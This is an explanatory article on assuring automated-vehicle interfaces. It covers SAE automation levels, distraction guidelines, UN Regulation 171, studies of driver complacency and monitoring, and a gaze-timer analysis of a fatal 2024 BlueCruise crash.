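# Assuring the human–machine interface of automated vehicles: keeping the operator engaged and able to take over

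## What has to be assured, and why concern moved from controls to attention

The human–machine interface of an automated vehicle is everything the vehicle and its operator use to inform, monitor and command each other. It includes the steering wheel, pedals, buttons, displays, warning sounds and a camera that tracks the driver's eyes. Assuring the interface means showing, with evidence an outsider can check, that the person using it can do whatever share of the driving the design leaves to them, and will do so in ordinary use. Engineers at the carmaker do most of this work, and independent assessors and government authorities examine it.

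For a long time, assuring a vehicle's interface was mostly about controls and screens. Engineers had to show that a driver could retune the radio or enter an address without looking away from the road for too long. Cars that steer and brake for themselves pose a harder problem, because they may still need a person to notice what they miss or take the wheel when they reach their limits, and that person has much less to do in the meantime. How much a car depends on the person varies with the kind of automation, so an assessor has to identify that first.

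### Who is driving at each level

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It divides driving into steering, controlling speed, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to other road users. It excludes deciding where to go and when. The six SAE levels describe how a person and a system share the task of driving.

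A commuter might drive from home to a motorway, run into a traffic jam, come to a crash scene where police are diverting cars, and later leave at an exit.

| SAE level | On the motorway | At the crash scene |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | The driver does all the driving. The car may warn, or brake briefly in an emergency. | The driver sees it and reacts. |
| 1, driver assistance | The system controls either speed or steering. The driver does the rest. | The driver sees it and reacts. |
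| 2, partial automation | The system steers and controls speed. The driver watches the road and the system throughout. | The driver has to notice it, warning or no warning, and take over at once. |
| 3, conditional automation | In the jam, the system does all the driving and the driver may look away. | The system issues a takeover request and drives on for at least several seconds. The driver takes over. |
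| 4, high automation | The system does all the driving. The person in the driver's seat is a passenger. | The system copes, or stops the car safely by itself. |
| 5, full automation | As at Level 4, on any road a typical driver could manage. | As at Level 4. |

When a Level 3 system can drive depends on its operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for. In this example the domain is dense motorway traffic, so the commuter drives until the car reaches the jam and again once the jam clears. A Level 4 motorway system also reaches the edge of its domain, at the exit, and may alert the person to resume driving. If that person has fallen asleep, the system performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, bringing the car to a safer state, usually a stop, without anyone's help.

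The difference between Levels 2 and 3 matters most for assurance. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a chart of the levels for the general public, describes people using a Level 2 feature as driving even with their feet off the pedals and without steering, and they must supervise constantly. People using a Level 3 feature are not driving, but must drive when the feature requests it. SAE International draws the same line by separating monitoring from what it calls receptivity, and illustrates it with a fire alarm. Someone can hear the alarm and react without having watched it beforehand. A Level 3 driver can likewise wait for an alert from the car, but a Level 2 driver must supervise without relying on one.

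A Level 3 driver must do slightly more than respond to takeover requests, though. *Level 3 Automated Driving*, an explainer from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group, states that some systems may let the driver send emails or watch a video, but that a mechanical failure can require the driver to take over without a request. SAE International gives the example of a tyre blow-out, in which the driver should feel the car pull to one side and respond. The driver is not expected to notice that the glass has fallen out of a side mirror, or to catch hazards that a working system has missed.

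The scheme leaves no room for intermediate duties. One of the standard's drafters, interviewed in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), dismissed the label "Level 2-Plus" because "There are no in-betweens!" The rule is clear enough for designers, but drivers may not understand it. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) studied how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use the levels, and found a gap between the clarity the scheme provides and what these groups understand. They also concluded that a clearly better scheme would be hard to propose.

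An assessor has another reason not to rely on the automation level alone. Manufacturers assign levels according to what they intend a feature to do, and in SAE International's view no set of tests could conclusively verify a level. The design also determines the driver's role, so the level specifies what the driver should do but not whether they will do it. For example, a person who falls asleep while using a Level 3 system still has the role of responding.

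### The older question: looking away to use a control

When drivers did all the steering, the question about the interface was whether someone could operate a control or screen without looking away from the road for too long. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US federal road-safety agency, quantified this in voluntary guidelines for electronic devices built into cars, covering tasks that a driver performs by looking and touching (NHTSA, 2013). Distraction of some kind figured in 17 per cent of the crashes that US police reported in 2010. Only 3 per cent of those distraction crashes, about 26,000, involved a device or control built into the vehicle.

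NHTSA wanted carmakers to block some activities outright for anyone driving, including video, automatically scrolling text, typing messages and reading web pages. Any other task had to pass a test of how long the driver looked away from the road, with main limits of 2 seconds for a single glance and 12 seconds in total for the task. NHTSA used manual radio tuning as the benchmark for tolerable distraction.

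One way to test a task used a driving simulator. Testers recruit 24 people, six from each of four age groups and half of them women, none of whom knows the device. After as much practice as they want, the participants drive along a simulated four-lane road at 50 mph, trying to stay about 70 metres behind another car, and perform the task once. An eye tracker, or an analyst going through video of the driver's face, times every glance away from the road ahead. The task passes if at least 21 of the 24 participants meet each of these limits:

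- their glances away average no more than 2 seconds;
- no more than 15 per cent of those glances last longer than 2 seconds;
- the glances add up to no more than 12 seconds.

The 2-second limit therefore tolerates the occasional long look, and three people in 24 can exceed it freely without failing the task.

The other test involves no driving. Goggles or a shutter alternately show participants the device for 1.5 seconds and hide it for 1.5 seconds until they finish the task. They may keep pressing buttons while they cannot see. Each person does the task five times, and the viewing time must average 12 seconds or less, the equivalent of eight looks, for at least 21 of the 24 participants. In either test, if participants make errors in more than half the trials, NHTSA classes the task as unreasonably difficult and recommends blocking it while the car is being driven.

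NHTSA chose to measure how long drivers look away from the road because research in everyday traffic had linked this to crash risk. It considered measures of driving performance, such as lane keeping, but left them out because none had an established link to crash risk. The specific cut-offs have less support. Some commenters on the draft objected that the agency had not shown that tasks longer than 12 seconds were less safe, while others wanted stricter limits. The agency did not set a binding standard, partly because differences between drivers made it hard to write a repeatable, objective test.

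One of NHTSA's principles for its guidelines was that the driver should control the interface "and not vice versa", but partial automation made this principle hard to follow.

### Why the car now has to check the driver

NHTSA set its limits on the assumption that the driver is also steering. In a car without automation, a driver who looks down for long enough will drift out of the lane or close in on the vehicle ahead. Drift is a crude measure of attention, and NHTSA had good reason not to base a test on it. But it roughly limits inattention, because the driver has to look up every few seconds to keep the car in its lane and clear of the vehicle ahead.

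Partial automation removes the limit on how long a driver can look away before the car's motion shows it. With the system steering and controlling speed, a driver can stare at a phone for half a minute and the car will follow the same path as if they had been watching the road. The lapse may not show until the car meets something the system cannot handle, so the first outward sign of inattention may be an emergency. Such events are expected at Level 2. SAE International notes that these features detect and respond to only some of what happens on the road, which is why a driver has to supervise them.

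Limits on tasks also become much less effective. A task such as entering an address has a beginning and an end, and a carmaker can lock it. Supervision lasts as long as the feature is on, perhaps for an hour, and a driver who stops supervising may not be touching anything the carmaker controls. The 2013 guidelines did not cover handheld phones. NHTSA recognised cognitive distraction, but its tests recorded only how long a task took the driver's eyes off the road, so they could not detect a driver who looked straight ahead while thinking about something else.

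Assurance now has to cover engagement, meaning whether the operator is watching the driving situation, understands it and is ready to act. The car therefore needs a way to assess engagement, such as a driver monitoring system, which infers the driver's state from signs such as gaze, head position, hands or steering input. SAE International considers monitoring the user useful mainly at Levels 2 and 3. Road experience has not shown much misuse of Level 1 features, and from Level 4 upwards the system can bring the car to a safe stop whatever the person is doing.

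### Regulation in two directions

This change is now part of vehicle law. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets the rules under which national authorities approve new vehicle types with partial automation. It took effect on 22 September 2024 and applies to passenger and goods vehicles. It was meant to set minimum safety requirements for any such system, whatever its technology, including systems that an older steering regulation did not allow. The driver stays responsible throughout. Under the regulation's reasoning, only a system at Level 3 or above may let the driver disengage, because only such a system can manage every situation reasonably expected within its operational design domain.

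In the introduction to the 2024 text, UNECE describes the human–machine interface as regulated "in two directions". The traditional one covers how the driver operates the system, such as switching it on, setting a maximum speed, and overriding it with the wheel or pedals. The other covers how the system keeps the driver engaged. It must check for hands on the wheel, eyes on the road or both, warn a driver who seems disengaged, and stop the car if the driver neither responds nor takes the necessary action. These requirements are meant to counter overreliance, because drivers tend to supervise a system less as it gets better.

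This second half is limited because monitoring picks up physical signs. UNECE concedes in the introduction that monitoring cannot directly assess whether the driver's mind is on the road. The definitions have the same weakness, less obviously. They equate "driver disengagement" with the system's determination that the driver is currently unable to perceive, plan or intervene safely. Read literally, this means that daydreamers whom the system takes for attentive drivers are not disengaged. An assessor who checked only that the car responds to disengagement, so defined, would miss these drivers, who matter most.

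Authorities check a system against the regulation using an audit of the manufacturer's documents, physical tests on tracks and public roads, and the manufacturer's monitoring of the system in use. The wording of each requirement reflects what kind of check is possible. "The system shall" means the car must do something in every relevant test, "shall aim to" means circumstances may prevent it, and "shall be designed to" means an assessor can judge it better from the design than from performance. The regulation does not cover drivers themselves. Manufacturers must supply information about what the system can do, but UNECE acknowledges that no authority can guarantee that drivers read or understand it. An instruction in the owner's manual to stay alert is therefore weak evidence that drivers do so.

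### Why ease of use still matters

The older work on controls and displays still matters. In *Considering human/machine interactions*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf treat the colours of alarm lights and the shapes of icons as basic matters, on which standards and reference books already give good guidance. They see the roles of people and computers, and the match between trust and actual dependability, as concerns that go beyond these basics. In practice the basics affect the larger concerns, because the driver learns from lights, icons and sounds who is supposed to be driving.

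Under Regulation 171, a system that is "on" may be active, assisting with steering and speed, or in stand-by, producing no control output. A system in stand-by may be ready to start, or some condition may be blocking it. A driver who has pressed the button and seen a symbol light up could reasonably believe that the car is steering when it is not.

Drivers can also mistake the level of automation. The standard assigns levels to features rather than to cars, so the commuter's car might offer partial automation on the open motorway and conditional automation in the jam. The driver's duty changes between the two, but the seat, wheel and view stay the same. Bloomfield and colleagues cite truck drivers who used Level 2 features as though they were Level 3 and whose attention lapsed as a result. They also cite people who rent or borrow a car and, out of habit from their own, rely on the automation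 for something this model does not do. A confusing display, which used to mean an extra second or two of looking, can in these cases leave nobody watching the road.

### What a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It brings together evidence about displays, monitoring and drivers' behaviour, which comes from very different sources. The claim is what its makers want others to accept. The evidence consists of test results, analyses and records from the road, and the argument explains why that evidence, if sound, is enough to support the claim. For example, the claim might be that drivers who look away on a motorway will be ready again in time to avoid a crash. The argument would be that the camera detects when they look away and the warning brings their attention back, and the evidence would be trials in which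 this happened with ordinary drivers.

Laying out the reasoning this way lets an assessor challenge specific points. The camera may fail on drivers in sunglasses. People in the trials may have behaved better than usual because they knew they were being watched. The inference that drivers are ready to act once their eyes return to the road also needs its own evidence.

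## What a supervising driver can be relied on to do

Safety claims about a partly automated car assume that the driver will supervise it. An assessor has to test this assumption before judging any camera or warning sound, because the rest of the design must make up for whatever drivers cannot do. A driver's attention can fade when nothing happens, and trust can grow with each uneventful trip until the driver stops checking. A driver can also misjudge what the system can do, or lose track of whether it is on. These failures may look the same from the outside, but they need different remedies. For example, a reminder to look up does not help a driver who is already looking and expects the car to brake.

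### Watching for something that rarely happens

The problem is older than automated cars. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described it in industrial plants and on flight decks. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate what they can and leave operators the rest, including watching for faults. Bainbridge concluded from laboratory studies of vigilance that even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on something that hardly ever changes.

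Requiring plant operators to log readings did not ensure that they paid attention, because people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Someone who has only been watching is also poorly prepared to take over, because manual skills fade without use and it takes time to understand what the process is doing. Plant operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to gain that understanding, whereas a driver may have only a few seconds.

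Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh measured the effect in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). Forty people used a simple flight simulation on a computer, keeping a target centred and managing fuel by hand while the computer detected and dealt with most system faults. For some participants the computer's reliability stayed constant, and for others it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people in the constant group were much worse than those in the other group at catching the faults that the computer missed.

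*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment of this design, with 24 adults, in more detail. The computer caught 14 of every 16 faults at its better setting and 9 at its worse setting. People whose computer alternated between the two settings were soon catching more than 80 per cent of the faults it missed. Those whose computer stayed at one setting caught well below that, with no significant difference between the better and worse settings. Within that range, then, people's monitoring depended more on whether the computer's reliability varied than on how reliable it was.

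In the 1993 experiments, participants detected faults very well when that was their only task, which fits poorly with the half-hour limit. But faults were far more frequent in the laboratory than they would be on a motorway. Even the better computer in the 1992 report missed two faults every ten minutes, whereas a driver might go for weeks without having to correct the car. An assessor should therefore not treat half an hour as the point at which drivers stop paying attention, or assume that they are safe before it. The experiments suggest that competition from other tasks is a large part of the problem, and a driver's phone can provide such a task.

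Car owners may also recognize the instructions in the 1992 experiment. The researchers told participants to concentrate on the other two tasks because the computer was handling the monitoring, and also to supervise the computer.

### What drivers do with their eyes and hands

Naturalistic studies record people on ordinary trips, usually with cameras in the car. Gaspar and Carney (2019), in *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention*, filmed ten people commuting in a Tesla Model S on a busy interstate for a week and asked them to use Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation, as much as they felt comfortable doing. Overall, the drivers spent 74 per cent of their glance time on the road ahead and 13 per cent on the instrument panel. With Autopilot on, their single glances were longer, and so were their longest runs of repeated looking away. These outliers can be hard to see in an average,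 but a driver may miss a stopped car during one very long look away.

Morando and colleagues' *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (2021) examined 290 occasions on which drivers switched Autopilot off in non-critical situations. Glances away from the road were longer while Autopilot was on, and fewer of them were related to driving. According to a passage quoted by ScienceAlert, drivers did not compensate with longer looks ahead. The driver, car and road were almost the same before and after each switch. But drivers chose when to switch, and anyone who has just taken the wheel has a reason to look at the road, so Autopilot may not explain all of the difference.

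The same group studied the start of these episodes in *Visual attention and steering wheel control* (2021), using recordings of 16 Tesla owners in free-flowing traffic. Immediately after switching Autopilot on, the owners looked down and towards the centre console more, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32 per cent. The change was too fast for fading vigilance to explain, and the owners seem more likely to have decided that the car now needed less watching.

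Studies of other cars, using other methods, found similar results. *Evaluating driver eye glance behavior and secondary task engagement* covered 19 drivers in Virginia, who spent more time looking away from the road and were more likely to browse on their phones when their systems were active than when the systems were available but off. In an online questionnaire, *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, 79 per cent of respondents said they always watched the road when driving manually, and 62 per cent said they did so during partly automated driving.

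### How trust builds over weeks

A week of recordings is too short to show much about habit. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Reagan, Teoh and colleagues had ten volunteers drive a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car offered adaptive cruise control, which manages only speed and distance, and Pilot Assist, which also steers. The longer people used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to handle a phone or take both hands off the wheel. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which took part in the study, reports in its summary, *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, that they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start. With adaptive cruise control alone, disengagement stayed at or below the level of manual driving.

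*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) extended the trial to 29 people in three groups. Group A largely repeats the 2021 data, so the two papers do not independently confirm each other. The figures below come from a fuller report of the same work, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024). The percentages are the share of highway driving time that people spent on something needing their eyes and hands, such as a phone, the car's controls, food or grooming.

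| Group | Weeks 1–2, manual | Weeks 1–2, Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4, manual | Weeks 3–4, Pilot Assist | Hours of Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 / 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.6 / 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 2.4 / 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 18.0 / 7.9 |

Groups A and B were at first more careful with the automation than without it, and by the end they were less careful. Growing trust would produce this pattern, but the last column is a reason for caution. Group B's figure of 24.7 per cent comes from little more than half an hour of driving in total by ten people. Nearly all of the activity it counts was eating, grooming and similar tasks, while phone and screen use in that group fell. Hands-free driving rose from 0.5 to 6.2 per cent of Pilot Assist time in group A and hardly occurred in group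 B.

Group C had no careful phase. These drivers were busy with something else for about a third of their Pilot Assist time from the first fortnight. They also drove far more miles than the earlier groups, and their training had emphasised the system's benefits, whereas the earlier groups had heard more about its limits. Volvo had also updated the software between groups, so the steering dropped out less often and the hands-off warnings became more urgent. The study cannot show which of these differences mattered, but it does show that a short trial can mislead, since groups A and B would probably have passed a test lasting a few days.

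One proposal, based on an analysis of two earlier naturalistic studies (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2019), is that drivers first learn a system's limits and later, once comfortable, let their attention wander. Groups A and B fit that sequence, but group C does not.

### Does the automation cause the distraction?

The Tesla commuter study and the Volvo trials compared the same people with and without automation, so their results can't be explained by distractible people choosing automated cars. But in all of these studies the driver decided when to switch the system on. If drivers tend to use both automation and their phones on quiet stretches, distraction will be correlated with automation even if neither causes the other.

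Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023) designed their study, *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, around this problem. Thirty people who had never used partial automation commuted for six to eight weeks in one of five car models. On one randomly chosen day each week, the researchers told them not to use the automation. The researchers could therefore compare driving with the automation on to manual driving that drivers chose and to manual driving that they were told to do.

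Drivers using automation looked more tired, texted more and did more secondary tasks overall than when they had chosen to drive manually. But none of these differences was statistically significant when compared with the no-automation days, and only radio listening clearly increased. Drivers also used the automation less as traffic, weather or roadworks made driving harder. Much of the apparent effect therefore seems to come from when people switch the system on.

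This is serious evidence against the simple view that automation makes people tired and distracted. The comparison was somewhat uneven because it compared stretches where drivers had chosen to use automation with whole commutes. But those stretches were probably easier, which should have made automation look worse. Still, a null result from 30 people who knew they were on camera cannot rule out a real effect. The coders also recorded activities, not how long each glance lasted, so the study does not contradict the long glances that Gaspar and Carney found.

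Less reassuringly, among drivers who received warnings about their hands or eyes, the warnings became more frequent over the weeks. Some drivers hardly ever triggered one, while others got nearly two a minute and treated them as a nuisance to silence with a touch of the wheel or a quick look up.

Reduced workload benefits the driver, and the evidence here does not show that relaxed drivers always perform worse. For assurance, however, the driver has to notice what the system has missed and respond, as well as stay awake and off the phone.

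### Eyes on the road and no reaction

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested that last step on a track. Their 106 participants, all Volvo employees who did not work on automation, sat for half an hour in a car that followed another vehicle almost perfectly at up to 70 km/h. The lead vehicle then swerved, revealing an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag in the lane about three seconds ahead. Participants could also have seen the object from a bend 14 seconds before reaching it.

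In the first experiment, the researchers told 30 people that the car could drive itself for the whole route but that they should supervise it. They received no reminders to do so. More than a third looked away for over eight seconds at least once, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Only one person steered before the car braked by itself.

In the other two experiments, the car did not brake. The second gave 16 people a two-page manual and reminders whenever they looked away for too long. The third gave 60 people half an hour of training, with videos of situations the car could not handle, and reminded half of them to keep their hands on the wheel as well. The reminders brought drivers' eyes back to the road, but 21 of the 76 people (28 per cent) still hit the obstacle.

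Looking at the road still mattered. In the third experiment, 38 per cent of the drivers who crashed glanced away in the last five seconds, compared with 7 per cent of those who did not crash. But across the two experiments, about 15 of the 21 drivers who crashed did not look away at all in those seconds. Keeping hands on the wheel did not prevent crashes either. Nine of the 30 drivers who were reminded to do so crashed, against seven of the 30 who were not, a difference small enough to be chance. The usual explanation was that the drivers who crashed had expected the car to deal with the obstacle, or had realised too late that it would not.

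These crashes show that drivers can be visually engaged, with their eyes on the road, without being cognitively engaged, which includes expecting that they, and not the car, will have to act. That expectation depends on what drivers believe about the system, and half an hour of faultless automated driving on this track was enough to give some of them a false belief.

The 28 per cent figure is not an estimate of what would happen on a public road, because a test leader sat in the car ready to intervene, the obstacles were soft, and some participants said they had assumed hitting one would be harmless. Nobody drove the route manually for comparison. People who crashed reported more trust in the car, 6.2 on a seven-point scale against 3.8 for the others, but they gave the rating afterwards and may have been trying to explain why they had crashed.

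A newer simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026), does include manual driving. Drivers using automation made their first relevant manoeuvre later, and came closer in time to a collision, than when driving themselves. This delay in acting was much clearer than any delay in looking, since the researchers treated an isolated difference in how soon drivers first looked at one hazard as a possible fluke. On real roads, failures to look and to act can occur together, as in the 2024 Ford crashes, in which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US crash investigator, found both distraction and overreliance (*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, 2026).

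### Losing track of what is switched on

A driver who thinks the car is steering when the system is only in stand-by has mode confusion, a mistaken belief about the system's current state. This can happen even to a driver who understands the system's limits perfectly.

Drivers in the Volvo trials routinely had the opportunity to miss that assistance had stopped. According to Reagan and colleagues (2024), Pilot Assist was on but temporarily inactive for about an hour in total, compared with about 31 hours in which it was working, or roughly two minutes for every hour of assistance. Before the first software update, steering assistance could drop out in curves, in tunnels or beside an exit without lane markings, where it is dangerous for a driver not to notice that the car has stopped steering.

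Drivers can also switch the automation off by accident. In the interviews behind *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one Tesla user said it was hard not to switch Autopilot off when moving the wheel so that the car would detect their hands. In that case, the check on the driver's engagement can itself cause mode confusion.

Gershon, Mehler and Reimer (2023) found that when a system switched itself off, drivers took shorter looks at the road and moved their eyes repeatedly between the road and the instrument display, perhaps to find out what state the automation was in. If so, the display was drawing their attention away from the road when they most needed to watch it. None of these sources measures how often drivers are wrong about the mode, so a manufacturer would have to measure this for its own design.

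### Can better information or better drivers solve it?

In the track experiments, explaining the system more clearly to drivers did not eliminate collisions. Of those who had read the short manual, 31 per cent hit the obstacle, compared with 27 per cent of those who had classroom training with videos. The groups were small, so the experiments could have missed a modest benefit. Bainbridge had predicted the limits of such training for plant operators, arguing that people understand and remember little of what they learn in a classroom unless they practise it.

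Drivers sometimes fail to follow even plain instructions. In the commuting study by Cooper and colleagues, drivers used the automation in 26 of the 317 recordings from days when they were supposed to leave it off. The researchers attributed this to misunderstanding. The volunteers had received an hour of supervised practice on the road, far more than most buyers get.

Drivers might learn more from experiencing failures than from a manual, since people monitored the flight simulation well when its reliability varied. But one failure was not enough on the track. In the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane halfway through the drive, and 6 of the 16 participants let it. Fifteen minutes later, five hit the rubbish bag. Adding failures on purpose would be a poor remedy, since Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting the system. She also suggested regular periods of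 manual control, which is easier to apply to a car, although none of these road studies tested whether it helps.

Many drivers supervise well. In the two track experiments without automatic braking, 72 per cent avoided the obstacle, and many commuters in the naturalistic studies behaved sensibly for weeks. These results may justify a system that helps attentive drivers, but not a safety claim covering everyone who buys the car. Makers cannot choose their customers, and in an emergency other road users depend on whoever is driving.

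### Prove it, design it out or withdraw it

An assessor can turn each weakness into a written assumption and ask the maker either to show that it holds with drivers like those who will use the car or to change the system so that safety no longer depends on it. Otherwise the maker has to withdraw the assumption, along with any claim or permitted use that relied on it. Bainbridge proposed a strict version of this rule for failures that develop within seconds, under which the response must be automatic and reliable. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

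The table applies the method to an imaginary partial automation feature for motorways. Another assessor could reasonably decide some rows differently.

| Weakness | Assumption in the maker's first draft | Decision | What the maker has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilance falls | Drivers will watch an uneventful road for an hour without help. | Withdraw | Claim instead that the car notices lapses and restores attention in time, and test that claim. |
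| Trust grows | Drivers supervise as well in their second month as on their first day. | Prove | Record ordinary buyers for two months or more, with randomly chosen days without automation. Report the most distracted drivers separately from the average. |
| Drivers misjudge limits | Drivers who have read the manual know that the car may not brake for a stationary vehicle. | Design out | Make the system brake reliably for stationary vehicles at every speed it allows, or lower the maximum speed until it can. |
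| Drivers lose track of the mode | Drivers always know whether the car is steering. | Prove | Let the steering drop out without notice in a controlled trial. Measure how soon drivers steer, and ask them which mode they thought was active. |
| Drivers look but do not act | A driver whose eyes are on the road will brake or steer when necessary. | Withdraw | Treat gaze as necessary but insufficient. Claim readiness only for situations in which drivers facing a surprise obstacle, after a long faultless drive, acted in time. |

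## Measuring whether the driver is engaged

If a carmaker cannot claim that drivers will keep watching the road on their own, it has to claim that the car will detect when they stop. Sensors register only physical signs, so an assessor has to know which lapses in attention produce such signs and whether the software detects them soon enough to matter.

### What each sensor picks up

| Sensor | What it measures | What it misses |
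|---|---|---|
| Steering torque | Twisting force on the wheel | Hands that rest on the wheel without moving it, and anything the eyes are doing |
| Touch-sensitive wheel | Contact between a hand and the rim | Where the driver is looking, and what the other hand is holding |
| Camera, head position | The direction the face points | Eyes that move while the head stays still |
| Camera, gaze | The direction the eyes point | What lies along the line of sight, and whether the driver takes it in |
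| Camera, eyelids | How far and for how long the eyes close | A wide-awake driver whose mind is elsewhere |

Both kinds of wheel sensor detect only whether a hand is on the wheel. A touch-sensitive rim does this better, because the driver does not have to nudge the wheel for the sensor to detect a hand. But in the track experiments described earlier, drivers with their hands on the wheel still hit the obstacle, and a driver can easily hold the wheel with one hand and a phone with the other.

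Cameras come closer to measuring the driver's attention. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, distinguishes two kinds of movement in its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026): "owl" movements, in which the driver turns their head, and "lizard" movements, in which mainly the eyes move. A system that tracks only the head will miss lizard movements. The protocol treats an eyelid closure of 1 to 2 seconds as a microsleep and one of 3 seconds or more as sleep.

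Automation also takes away a useful sign of drowsiness, variation in the driver's steering. Ford's drowsiness feature relies on this sign, so it works only while the driver is steering. The separate camera system in the Ford cars discussed below monitored drivers for distraction and could not detect drowsiness or drunkenness.

UNECE's Regulation 171 requires partially automated systems to monitor both the driver's hands and eyes. Systems judge visual disengagement mainly by gaze, but may use head position when they cannot determine gaze or when head position allows earlier detection. Combining signals makes it harder for drivers to defeat the monitoring on purpose, a foreseeable misuse that manufacturers must guard against.

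### One image from San Antonio

On 24 February 2024, shortly before 10 pm, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling along Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, at about 75 mph. BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation, was steering and controlling the speed in hands-free mode. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the same lane. The road was straight and lit, with a clear view of the Honda for about 12 seconds at that speed, and another driver had already changed lanes to avoid it. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered away before the Ford hit the Honda, killing the Honda's driver.

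The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) attributes the Ford driver's failure to respond to distraction, probably by the navigation display, and to overreliance on the automation. The driver, who was following directions to a charging station, later told Ford that he might have glanced at the screen but "was definitely paying attention to the road". Ford had designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car was traveling above 65 mph, so that it would not brake for signs and bridges. The owner's manual did not mention this limit.

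Two seconds before the impact, a camera on the steering column saved a picture of the driver. It shows a man in glasses, sitting upright and facing forwards, with his head turned slightly to the right. His left eye looks closed and his right eye partly open. A typical monitoring system would process such an image in five steps:

1. Software finds the face, then landmarks such as the pupils, eyelids and corners of the eyes. Glasses and lowered lids leave it less to work with.
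2. It estimates which way the head and eyes point. This driver's head alone would suggest that he was looking more or less ahead.
3. It extends the line of gaze into a map of the cabin and finds the zone where the line lands. Ford's zones included the windscreen, instrument panel, centre console, side windows and footwells, and only the windscreen counted as attentive. The car's record for this moment puts the driver's gaze on the centre console.
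4. It updates a timer. The driver had been looking at the console for 1.2 seconds.
5. It compares the timer with a threshold. Ford's was 5 seconds, so the driver counted as attentive.

Errors in the early steps carry through to the end. The gaze estimate in this model could be off by up to 4.1 degrees, or about 6.6 centimetres at the lower edge of the windscreen, enough to confuse a look at the road with a look at the top of the dashboard. But in San Antonio, as far as the record shows, the camera and software located the driver's gaze correctly, and the weak point was the rule for interpreting it.

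### How a glance reset the timer

The driver spent 4 of the last 5 seconds before the impact looking at the screen, in three glances of 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each glance he looked at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds respectively. The car rated him attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, and gave no alert.

Ford defined distraction as looking away from the road continuously for more than 5 seconds. Any look at the road of at least 0.2 seconds reset the timer, so it never exceeded 1.6 seconds. The recorder stored one reading every 0.2 seconds, so the driver's final "glance" at the road was a single reading.

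None of his looks at the screen would have broken the older US guideline for controls and displays either, since each lasted less than 2 seconds. The pattern was dangerous because he saw so little between them. The NTSB cites a laboratory study in which people watched very short clips of road scenes, half of them containing a hazard. To be right 80 per cent of the time, younger people needed about a quarter of a second and older people nearly half a second. In another study, only 1 per cent of the scenes contained a hazard, and people who saw the scenes briefly missed 57 per cent of the hazards. A quiet motorway at night is much more like the second study, where hazards were rare. A look of 0.2 seconds is therefore very weak evidence that a driver has seen what is ahead, let alone understood that it is not moving.

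### Adding the glances up

Other methods track where the driver has looked over time. The simplest of four gaze algorithms that NHTSA compared adds up the time spent looking away within a 6-second window. Another combines the length of the current glance with the accumulated total.

Little evidence supports the thresholds for such methods. A review for the European Commission found one limit for the 6-second window, a total of 2 seconds looking away, and traced it to a single source. It also found two contradictory limits for total glance time. The San Antonio driver would have exceeded the 2-second limit 2.6 seconds before the impact, even if the count had started from zero when the recording began.

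AttenD, also in NHTSA's comparison, replaces the window with a buffer of attention that can hold up to 2 seconds. Looking away drains it and looking back refills it. In its simplest form, with both happening at the same rate, the update rule is:

- eyes off the road: new buffer = old buffer − time elapsed, but never below 0;
- eyes on the road: new buffer = old buffer + time elapsed, but never above 2.

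The driver counts as distracted when the buffer reaches zero. A single 2-second look away empties a full buffer, and so does a series of shorter looks with too little time looking at the road between them. AttenD also separates glances that driving requires, such as those at the mirrors and speedometer, from other glances. The table compares the simple buffer with Ford's timer, assuming the buffer was full and the timer was at zero when the recording began.

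| Seconds before impact | Driver looks at | Ford's timer at the end | Total time off the road | Buffer at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Screen | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Screen | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Screen | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0 | 4.0 | 0.2 |

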